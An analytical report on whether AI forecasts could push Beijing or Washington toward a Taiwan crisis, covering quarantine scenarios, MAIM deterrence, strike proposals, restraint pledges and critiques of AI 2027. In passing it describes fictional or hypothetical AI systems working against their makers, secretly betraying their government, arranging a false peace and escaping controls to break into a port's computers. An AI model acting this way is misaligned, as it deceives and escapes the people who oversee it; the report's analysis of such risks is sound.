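Beijing could put off an invasion and still try to take control of Taiwan. Freymann thinks Beijing would most likely pressure the island until it gives in, but he doubts Beijing would begin with a full blockade. He explains in The Wire China that a blockade would threaten every civilian on Taiwan, including about a million foreigners, and would give the United States time to bring in forces.

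In a quarantine, Beijing would instead order anyone trading with Taiwan to clear customs at a mainland port. Freymann expects companies such as Maersk and FedEx to obey. Beijing would hope that the American president then accepted the arrangement. The president's alternatives would be to start a war or to cause a worldwide economic crisis by disabling Taiwan's chip factories, perhaps with sanctions on China as well.

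Zelikow thinks Beijing may not need to threaten anyone. He argues that Taiwan's only international legal status is as a separate customs territory in the World Trade Organization. In 2020 Washington stopped recognising Hong Kong as one. Beijing could declare that Taiwan is no longer one either, and then choose which shipments to inspect. Zelikow is less impressed by another of Freymann's scenarios, in which the PLA openly prepares for an invasion to see whether Taiwan, investors or the American president will lose their nerve. He thinks it could backfire on Beijing.

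For a government worried about AI, one advantage of a quarantine over an invasion is that the chip factories would survive and their own engineers would keep running them. Freymann thinks Beijing could eventually control the materials going in and the chips coming out. That would give it more influence over American AI than ruined factories would. An American lead in AI might also do much less to deter a quarantine than an invasion. The US Hellscape plan would fill the strait with drones to stop an invasion fleet, but drones are of little use against freighters that are complying with customs checks.

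The approach is still risky. Washington might destroy the factories, or a coast guard inspection might lead to shooting. Freymann considers this kind of crisis the most dangerous scenario. He expects the danger to dip in 2027, while the Party Congress occupies Xi, and to peak in 2028, when Taiwan, the Philippines and the United States all hold elections. If he is right, a serious crisis could come within two years even if Beijing decides not to invade.

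Freymann's argument rests on interviews, war games and Chinese-language sources. Dutton (2026), in *‘Defending Taiwan’ and the Limits of Military-Only Deterrence*, finds several of his assumptions debatable. Dutton also worries about Freymann's remedy, which includes building a new economic bloc that could gradually cut its trade with China. If Beijing saw that bloc taking shape, it might act sooner. Pressure on Taiwan also takes time to work, and an AI forecast could convince Chinese leaders that they have less time.

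### What would make Beijing hurry

Suppose Chinese leaders accept that an automated coder will arrive in mid-2028. They can still wait if they expect to remain only a few months behind and think new weapons will take years to reach the strait. The same forecast would become a reason to hurry if they came to believe several of the following:

- The American lead will grow after 2028, because automated coders will speed up American research and China will lack the chips to keep up.
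- AI will shorten procurement and training too, so new weapons will arrive in months.
- Those weapons are not ready yet, but will make a landing hopeless by a date that Beijing can roughly predict.
- Pressure on Taiwan is failing, or will take longer than the time available.
- The United States will use its lead against China itself, and an attack on Taiwan can prevent this.

A leader who wants Taiwan for its own sake might hurry if he believed that a landing would soon be hopeless and that pressure had failed, even if he thought AI posed no danger to China. One who mainly fears American domination would also have to believe that attacking Taiwan could prevent it, and that belief is much harder to justify.

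## What window would Washington see?

American officials who expect America's lead in AI to grow would see a window opening. If they also expect AI to make Taiwan easier to defend, they have a reason to avoid a crisis until then, especially since a war would cut off the chips that sustain the lead. Dependence on those chips is also a reason to defend the island more firmly, though that reason would weaken as production moved to America. Washington would see a window closing if China seemed about to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Some American writers want Washington to respond by threatening or preparing attacks on a rival's AI programme, while others prefer promises of restraint or an AI industry that could survive an attack. These views rest almost entirely on argument, often by analogy with the Cold War, and little of it is about Taiwan.

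### Wait, defend or care less

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a general case for gaining time. They argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race, so that its leaders keep as many options as possible. Applied to Taiwan, this would mean avoiding a confrontation while American AI and the weapons based on it improve.

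American policy in 2026 partly fits that description. Washington and Beijing extended their trade truce by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States did not want to decouple from Chinese trade. But tariffs and farm exports explain these steps at least as well as AI does. Trump has described the delayed arms package for Taiwan as a negotiating chip, which suggests he is holding it back for a deal rather than to give AI laboratories more time.

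Withholding arms from Taiwan to delay a war can also lower the overall chance of winning it. Suppose, using invented figures, that war is inevitable and that the United States has a 60 percent chance of defending Taiwan successfully today and expects 80 percent in four years. If Washington sends the arms, there is a 40 percent chance that the war comes early, so its overall chance of success is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80, or 72 percent. If it withholds them to keep Beijing calm, its chance of success in an early war drops to 50 percent. Withholding them would then have to cut the chance of an early war from 40 to about 27 percent to break even. Delay would be worth more if it could prevent the war altogether.

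American optimism about AI could alarm Beijing. An official who says publicly that AI will soon make Taiwan impossible to invade gives Chinese leaders a reason to invade before that happens.

The argument for defending Taiwan more firmly starts with chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write in Lawfare that American companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres to reach AGI. For now, most of the chips for those data centres have to come from Taiwan. The Stimson Center argues that cooperation on those chips could also deepen American interest in the island. This is good evidence that the United States has more to lose than before, but it does not show that a president would fight.

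Fighting might not save the chip supply either, because a war could destroy the factories even if America won and Taiwan kept its self-government. A government that values the island mainly for its chips therefore needs to deter a war, which favours visible preparations well before a crisis. But the same government might accept a Chinese quarantine if the factories kept running and Beijing let the chips out, so chips are a weaker reason to defend Taiwan's freedom than they first appear.

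Vivek Ramaswamy took the third position when he sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2023. He said the United States should defend Taiwan until it no longer needed the island's semiconductors, a point he promised to reach by 2028, and that its commitment would change after that. His argument depends on how much of the US national interest in Taiwan consists of chips. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, so Americans had other reasons to care about the island.

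Suppose Washington values keeping Taiwan out of Beijing's control at 100, with 50 for the chips and 50 for everything else, including the confidence of allies such as Japan. If American factories replace 60 percent of the chips, the chips' value falls to 20 and the total to 70. Washington would still fight if it expected losses of 60, but no longer if it expected losses of 80.

As American production grows, an attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI each year, which gives Beijing a reason to attack sooner. But the United States may also become less willing to fight for the island, so Beijing could gain by waiting. A Chinese leader who wants Taiwan for its own sake should give more weight to America's willingness to fight than to the damage to American AI.

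Even if the United States could replace every Taiwanese chip with an American one, China could still put pressure on American AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for important components, many of which Beijing could compromise.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If Chinese leaders learned that an American project was about to produce superintelligence, they would expect it to endanger China if the Americans lost control of it, and that the Americans may use it to dominate China if they didn't. Beijing would therefore disable the project first, perhaps by secretly sabotaging its training and, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. Knowing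 this, American leaders would not try for a monopoly, and the same threat would restrain China.

MAIM is one part of a larger strategy that also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive, so its inventors are not asking Washington to stop developing AI. They think sabotage is easy enough that the United States and China are already close to deterring each other with the threat of it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, recommends that governments keep the arrangement stable by saying clearly how they would escalate, putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside those centres.

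In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others. Intelligence agencies would have to decide which step was the dangerous one, and he doubts they could do so reliably enough to justify starting a war.

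Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence. Its opponent's intelligence service would detect this 80 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when the rival was not that close. The chance of a true alarm in a given year is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 percent. About seven in ten alarms would be false, even though the service is fairly good at its job. The numbers are illustrative, but the result holds whenever the event is rare and the signs are ambiguous.

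Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry and to hide its work. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after being struck, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead depends on constant readiness to strike first, which Mazarr fears would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

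The proposed precautions answer some of these objections. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and notice a sudden expansion. They would find it much harder to judge what the next model could do, and opening data centres to a rival would also show it what to attack. I think the objection about thresholds is the most damaging, because better weapons would not solve it.

MAIM could make an attack on Taiwan either less or more likely. If Beijing believed it could stop an American bid for superintelligence by sabotage, it would have less reason to attack the island's chip factories for that purpose. If American data centres proved too hard to sabotage, the factories would be an easier target, though cutting off future chips would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished. Because Beijing has many other reasons to want Taiwan, American leaders might be unable to tell whether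 an attack was a limited response to their AI programme or the start of a conquest, and the two would call for very different answers.

### Stokes's proposal to prepare for strikes

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI first. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and does not predict when it will arrive. It follows the rivalry through four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. It recommends that officials hold an exercise on when and how Washington should act against a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China succeeds.

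Stokes's options for intervention range from diplomacy and espionage to sabotage and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has finished building AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling strikes "the final option" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He wants officials to think strikes through in advance, but the article's headline makes him sound keener on them than he is.

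Other parts of the report weaken the case for ever launching a preventive strike. Stokes says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. He also says that AGI might arrive gradually and unobserved. A preventive strike makes sense only if AGI is decisive and others can see it coming. Otherwise a president would risk nuclear war over a capability that might not matter much, or without knowing when to act. An exercise might be useful because it would force officials to face this problem.

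RAND found that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's, which is another reason to think such a strike unlikely. Beijing might consider one more likely, though. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, likened talk of such strikes to terrorism. It noted that founders and staff of the think tank had served in the White House and suggested that the idea could reach official policy the same way. It also warned that any country's chip plants or power grids might one day count as a "strategic threat". The newspaper has an obvious interest in making Washington look reckless, and it called for cooperation on AI, not military preparations. Still, a Chinese planner cannot be sure that the Pentagon would ignore the proposal.

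Stokes has written separately about how other countries would respond to a Taiwan crisis, but the summary and recommendations of his AGI report do not mention the island. A strike on the Chinese mainland would probably involve Taiwan anyway. Beijing would look for American AI assets to hit in return, and Taiwan's chip factories are much closer to China than any in Arizona. Chinese leaders would also already be at war with the United States, so they would lose one of their best reasons for leaving Taiwan alone. The United States could therefore lose its chip supply after an attack meant to protect its lead in AI.

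### Could Washington promise restraint?

Instead of threatening its rivals, the United States could try to convince them that it would not use advanced AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what would make such a promise believable. It defines restraint as not threatening another country's survival, even if American AI systems made that easy. The paper argues that Washington should consider restraint alongside other policies, but does not claim that it is the best one. The purpose would be to protect Americans from a preventive war, rather than to benefit China.

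Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. First, AI would increase the gains from breaking the promise. Suppose a government would lose 30 points in reputation by breaking its word and gain 20 from dominating its rivals, so it keeps its word. If AI raises the gain to 100, the same loss of reputation no longer deters it. A dominant country might also care less about its reputation, since others could do little to punish it, and American voters might not mind if their leaders broke a promise to an adversary.

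Spending money now does not solve this. If Washington pays 10 today to show its good intentions, that 10 is gone whether or not it later keeps its promise. Breaking the promise would still gain it 100 and lose it 30 in reputation, so it would be 70 better off than if it kept the promise. An aggressive government would therefore make the same payment to look peaceful, and wait.

The other obstacle is that intentions change. Presidents leave office, and sincere people may change their minds once dominance is within reach. Chinese leaders might believe everything Trump's negotiators said and still worry about his successor.

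These obstacles would be overwhelming if Beijing were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it. Patell and Guest think real leaders would be much less sure. Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if it is, and a 60 percent chance that it would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall chance is 15 percent. If domination would be ten times as bad for China as a preventive war, he has a motive to fight whenever that chance is above 10 percent. Measures that lowered the chance of the United States using its advantage this way from 60 to 30 percent would bring the overall chance down to 7.5 percent and remove the motive.

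That example assumes, like Patell and Guest's own model, that a war would certainly stop the American programme. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping it, the leader would have no motive to fight until the danger reached 20 percent, so less restraint would be needed to remove that motive. The restraint also need not last forever, since China might be satisfied with a promise that held until it had caught up.

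Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough and suggest combining several. They do not discuss Taiwan, so the last column of the table applies their ideas to it.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness | Difficulty over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge to respect sovereignty | Breaking it would damage America's reputation | A dominant country might not care | Beijing could read it as a promise to stay out of Taiwan |
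| Rules for AI systems | Developers train their systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can often get round such rules | The systems would need a position on whose territory Taiwan is |
| A larger role for Congress | The president must consult it before a first strike | A short attack by machines might not meet the law's definition of armed conflict | A badly drafted law could also delay help to Taiwan |
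| Escrow | The United States keeps AI chips in another country, which can seize them if it breaks its promise | Losses that look large today may seem trivial to a country with powerful AI | The host would have to judge whether defending Taiwan broke the promise |
| Active shields | Weapons have built-in limits and fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side might deceive the sensors | The parties would have to agree whether an attack on Taiwan counts |

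*Escrow and active shields are speculative, and Patell and Guest think Washington very unlikely to accept such limits on its own power today.*

Careful drafting would not resolve the difficulties over sovereignty. Patell and Guest cite the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué as an example of an American pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty. In the same document, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. They also point out that Washington partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping another country defend itself, and that it could use the same reasoning to excuse an AI-enabled attack. Defending Taiwan would be the obvious case. Beijing would fear a promise that exempted the island's defence, but without that exemption Taiwan would be left exposed.

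A narrower promise might avoid this. Washington could promise never to use AI to disarm China's nuclear forces or overthrow its government, and say openly that it remained free to help Taiwan resist an invasion. This is what Patell and Guest mean by restraint, read strictly, since defending Taiwan does not threaten China's survival. The promise would leave the dispute over the island unchanged but weaken the separate motive for war, fear of American AI. Beijing would still have to believe that the United States would keep the promise even while losing a war.

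### AGI Rideout and resilience

Frelinger and Mueller want rivals to have little to gain from attacking American AI. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would build an AI industry that could keep working after an attack, and defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals develop. The country would neither race for AGI nor try to hold AI back. They base the idea on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

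Mazarr proposes something similar, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It includes hidden, dispersed and well-protected data centres, better intelligence on Chinese progress and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He would add formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI. He accepts that such promises would be weak on their own and hopes to build further agreements on them.

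His argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. If it does, neither country will face a single moment at which it must act or lose. He notes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This agrees with Qian's findings. He concedes that one clear, profound threshold could change either side's thinking.

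Resilience removes a way for a country that fears American domination to stop the American programme without a full war. It could also move the danger towards Taiwan, because if the data centres are well protected and the chip factories are not, the factories become the weak point of the system. An AI industry that depends on one island for its chips is hardly resilient, though neither Mazarr nor Frelinger and Mueller's own summary of their strategy mentions Taiwan.

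Stockpiling chips would be expensive. If American compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 58 percent in six months. To replace half of that growth during a six-month blockade, the country would need a reserve equal to 29 percent of its installed compute, or nearly half of what it added in the previous year. Those chips would sit idle unless war came, while newer designs made them obsolete. American companies that cannot get enough chips today would be reluctant to store so many.

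The military half of the strategy fits Taiwan better. Defences against AI-enabled weapons would presumably include ways to find and stop an invasion fleet, which Taiwan needs whether or not AGI is ever developed. Of the proposals discussed here, this one depends least on being able to predict AI.

### Where the US–China AI dialogue stands

The two governments are talking about AI, though so far mainly about accidents. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, held the first session during their negotiations of 20–23 September. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, however, the American side described the November meeting as the first. UDN reports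 that later in November both governments confirmed the next session for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade talks.

In their AI dialogue, the United States and China have mainly agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also told the audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences.

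According to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster gave a more detailed list, which it attributed to people involved in the negotiations. The account suggested that the two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and give China a full part in wider discussions of AI governance. The United States had not published an agenda when the list appeared.

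Much of the practical work remains. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

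Taiwan does not appear in any of these published accounts of the dialogue, but the channel could still matter in a crisis there. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped its controls during a Chinese quarantine of the island and broke into the computers of a port in Fujian. Chinese officers might take it for the start of an American attack. A prompt warning could stop them from responding to an accident as if it were an attack, provided they believed the warning. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

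A warning about an accident does not address the commitment problem, because it contains no promise about how either country would use a lead. Patell and Guest do not consider private diplomatic assurances credible, but they think regular meetings can help the countries work toward commitments that would be damaging to break. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the talks will get that far soon. He told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

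## How do scenario writers combine the two timelines?

Most scenario writers who include Taiwan in a story about AI treat a Chinese attack as a possible response to the American lead, but the attack never happens. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Chinese leaders discuss action against Taiwan in mid-2026 and again in August 2027, but neither of its two endings includes an invasion or a blockade. A few forum writers instead start with a war that has other causes and ask how it would affect AI. Such stories can show whether a chain of events makes sense, but they are very weak evidence of how likely it is.

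### The main scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out the overlap in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, noted that Taiwan watchers expected China to be ready to invade by about the same year, and feared that the last stage of the AI race might take place during a world war. He did not describe how such a war would start.

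*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes a one-paragraph scenario in which an American company working with the US government builds AI that can do almost all remote work in early 2026. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence and threatens a "hot war" unless they stop. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the US government lets China check that American AI is advancing slowly. The inspections are mostly one-sided because the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips.

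Taiwan does not appear in that story. Scher and Thiergart were writing about how governments could inspect each other's AI programmes, so they needed a reason for governments to want inspections, and a threat of war quickly provides one. They call the story plausible but not necessarily what they expect.

In a later scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 only because the United States has launched cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites this scenario as an example of how AI forecasters tie any conflict to AI.

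Other writers give Beijing its own reasons to act. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China has always planned to invade Taiwan and brings the date forward by a year or two, to late 2026. American politicians have lost interest in the island because it now exports so little to the United States. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory, and China loses its chance of a short-term lead in compute.

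*An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* (2025) begins with a blockade in April 2028. China lets ships leave the island if they submit to inspection, makes departing aircraft land on the mainland first, and threatens to bomb the runways of any airport that lets a plane break the rule. The writer claims little expertise and assumes only that Beijing wants control of Taiwan within a few years, whatever force that takes.

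*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, written during the war with Iran, describes a war over Taiwan that joins the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the scenario, China wins control of the island, economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble, and Chinese AI leads the world by 2030 or earlier.

Military analysts build their scenarios differently. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict* (Boyd, Gady and Nouwens, 2023) reports on a workshop about an unexpected Taiwan crisis in 2027 and an anticipated one in 2032. It sets up the 2027 crisis with China's domestic politics, US relations with Taiwan, international politics and the military balance before turning to technology.

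| Scenario | AI milestone | Action over Taiwan | Trigger | Who gains | How the writer describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | AGI plausible by 2027 | None plotted | – | – | An argument about where AI is heading |
| Scher and Thiergart | Early 2026, AI that does almost all remote work | None; China threatens war | Fear of American superintelligence | China wins inspections, and both avoid war | Plausible, not necessarily expected |
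| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence in December 2027 | Discussed, never carried out | America's lead in compute | The AI systems, which kill almost everyone in 2030 | A forecast |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence in April 2028 | China prepares to invade but does not | Fear of an American lead that China can't close | The United States | A more hopeful ending, not a recommendation |
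| 2034 scenario | AI race still under way in 2034 | Blockade in 2034 | US cyberattacks on Chinese AI | – | – |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | – | Invasion in late 2026 | A long-standing Chinese plan | China takes the island but not its chip production | – |
| *An Optimistic Scenario for Taiwan* | – | Blockade from April 2028 | China's wish to control the island | – | The writer's guesses |
| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | China leads in AI by 2030 or earlier | War, around 2027 | Wars elsewhere give China an opening | China | "Just a scenario" |

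### What Chinese leaders know in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues follow two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has long preferred factories to software, but Communist Party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts merging China's AI researchers into one national project and sends most new chips to a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant.

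Some Party members then ask whether China should blockade or invade Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. The leadership doesn't answer them, because it has a less drastic option. Its spies could steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, but perhaps only once, so the leaders debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

In AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, but neither tries to interrupt the chip supply.

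In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which programs better than any human. Beijing learns what Agent-3 can do and what OpenBrain plans next before American counterintelligence catches the last Chinese spy. By August Chinese leaders think that small differences in AI will soon become critical differences in military power. China is only two months behind, but AI speeds up its research tenfold and OpenBrain's 25-fold, and new American export controls will probably widen the gap.

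In Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027, the doves in Beijing suggest another theft, perhaps by breaking into a data centre in person. The hawks want action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also asks for an arms control treaty, but American diplomats are not interested. The scenario then returns to OpenBrain without explaining why the hawks lost the argument.

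### Why an attack would have made little sense

Beijing's restraint is easier to justify than the story makes it look. If American compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and a tenth of new supply survives the loss of Taiwan, an attack in mid-2026 would have left the United States with about 67 percent less compute than expected in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. On the same assumptions, an attack in August 2027 would have left it with only about 24 percent less.

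In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the White House also has a plan to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. That would more than replace a loss of 24 percent. Even after a mid-2026 attack, OpenBrain would be only about 18 percent short of its planned compute. The hawks therefore make their strongest case a year after an attack would have done the most harm, and even an attack at that earlier point might not have done enough.

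An attack on Taiwan that cut off 90 percent of the United States' new chip supply could also have cut off nearly half of China's. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that in the year to mid-2026 China gained the equivalent of 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips from Huawei, 450,000 from smugglers and 250,000 from legal imports. The smuggled and imported chips, most of them made by TSMC, were 47 percent of the total.

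None of these reasons appears in the story. A reader could easily conclude that Beijing held back because the plot required it.

### How the two endings treat Taiwan

In October 2027, a committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which has shown signs of working against its makers. In the race ending, they keep using it. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader understands that American AI could soon make it easy to overthrow his government, and his own safety experts have made him afraid of AI in general. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president refuses.

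According to the theory of preventive war, Beijing's motive to attack is strongest at this point in *AI 2027*. The expected shift in power is large and fast, Chinese leaders believe in it, and diplomacy has failed. Yet China does not attack Taiwan, the data centres or anything else, and this ending never mentions Taiwan. The two countries build up arms until 2029, when their AI systems arrange a false peace. A year later the AI kills almost everyone. An attack on Taiwan in November 2027 would have come too late to stop superintelligence in December, but a leader who feared for his government's survival might have tried something else, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why China's leader does not.

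In the slowdown ending, the committee votes for caution. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a weaker system that people can monitor, and DeepCent catches up. The president then combines the compute of the leading American companies, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. In December 2027, China considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, and the writers add that it was preparing to invade Taiwan "anyway". Diplomats discuss war, a pause, joint research and an international regulator, but the two governments end up doing nothing.

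That remark is the story's clearest hint that Beijing might want Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips. It also makes the peaceful outcome harder to explain, because China now has a second motive and a shrinking chance to carry out its invasion plans, but still does not act. In February 2028 OpenBrain's new AI warns the president that racing ahead could lead to war, possibly nuclear. He races anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that the two sides could probably make a deal before a war went nuclear. The two countries' superintelligences negotiate a treaty that July. China's AI secretly betrays its own government, which falls in 2030.

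Kokotajlo and his co-writers take war seriously. In its short summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project predicts that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Both of the scenario's endings, however, include a deal and no war between the United States and China. A third ending in which the hawks won the argument in August would have been a much harder test of the group's assumptions about chips.

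### Removing Taiwan's chips from the story

The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) combines the compute figures behind *AI 2027* with a hypothetical war that destroys Taiwan's factories in March or November 2026. The writer chose early dates because forecasters foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine only about six months ahead.

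OpenBrain starts in May 2025 with about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. Its compute normally grows about 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031. DeepCent's compute also jumps 2.5-fold in May 2026, when China merges its AI projects. After the invasion, the flow of new chips to American companies shrinks by a factor of 12 to 18. Washington may respond by giving OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which would multiply OpenBrain's compute by 2.5.

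The post tries two rules for turning compute into progress. Under the first, the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips only double it. Under the second, the speed rises in direct proportion to compute, because once AI systems do the research, more chips can run more AI researchers.

| Rule and assumption | Taiwan lost in March 2026 | Taiwan lost in November 2026 |
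|---|---|---|
| Square root, China steals Agent-2 | American leadership lasts three months | Eight months |
| Proportional, OpenBrain gets its rivals' compute | China draws level after 37 months | 41 months |
| Proportional, OpenBrain does not get it | – | 33 months |

*Months in the last two rows run from May 2025. "Draws level" means that DeepCent has done as much computing in total as OpenBrain.*

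The post does not explain how it measures the period of American leadership in the first row, so those figures are mainly useful for comparing with each other. If China never stole Agent-2, the United States would keep its lead under the square-root rule despite the invasion.

The slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain's lead, which lets it stop to build a safer model without falling behind. The writer concludes that losing Taiwan in March 2026 would make that ending impossible or very unlikely, and that a November loss could do the same if the American economy ran into trouble or OpenBrain failed to get its rivals' compute.

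A serious flaw in the simulation is that its code cuts only the American chip supply, although the post assumes that both countries would have to rely on their own chips. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as if China bought nothing from Taiwan. If the November invasion also halved DeepCent's new supply, which is close to what the footnote in *AI 2027* implies, China would catch up after about 48 months instead of 41. Without the transfer of compute to OpenBrain, catching up would take about 38 months instead of 33.

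Transferring its rivals' compute to OpenBrain would let it do as much computing by August 2027 as it would otherwise have done by November, even though Taiwan's factories would have been gone for nine months. Washington could order the same transfer without a war, so the gain isn't a benefit of losing Taiwan. But it shows that a government willing to take over data centres could protect its leading company for a year or more.

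The date of the invasion matters less than either of these assumptions. Losing Taiwan eight months earlier brings the crossover forward by four months, while the transfer moves it by eight and the cut in China's supply by seven. *AI 2027* is therefore sensitive to a Taiwan war, but the result depends on how each government responds and how much China relies on the same factories. The forum writer discusses the governments' responses only briefly and is wrong about China's reliance on those factories.

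### Are the shared assumptions defended?

Most of these stories treat war as a consequence of AI. This is partly a sensible way to limit the subject, since a writer exploring AI's effects cannot also explore every other cause of war.

The omission matters more in a longer story. *AI 2027* covers less than three years before superintelligence arrives. At an illustrative 3 percent a year, the chance of an unrelated war in that time is about 8 percent, which a writer can reasonably ignore. A story that runs for eight years before any conflict leaves out a risk of more than 20 percent, or more than 50 percent if the annual chance is 10 percent, which is closer to some of the betting odds. The 2034 scenario therefore needs a better reason than *AI 2027* does for having no earlier war.

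The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* reports the view that American action in the Middle East could make Xi more likely to strike later this decade or early in the next. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* builds its plot on a similar link between wars elsewhere and Beijing's plans. A footnote in *AI 2027* gives an arms build-up around Taiwan as an example of a crisis the president might prioritize over AI, but no such crisis takes over the plot.

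Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* are also very well informed. The scenario supports part of this with a separate forecast of how well AI companies can protect their secrets, and in the story Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. But leaders may not believe good intelligence. Most academics, journalists and politicians in the story still underestimate AI in May 2027, yet by August Chinese leaders have reached much the same conclusions as the White House. *AI 2027* gives little reason to expect the two governments to agree so quickly.

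The Chinese reception of *AI 2027* offers limited evidence on this point. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream coverage left out the US-China race to superintelligence. An editor, a cautious journalist or a censor could have made that choice, and the paper cautions against reading much into one case. The omission does not show that officials ignored the race, because a censor might have removed it precisely because officials thought it important.

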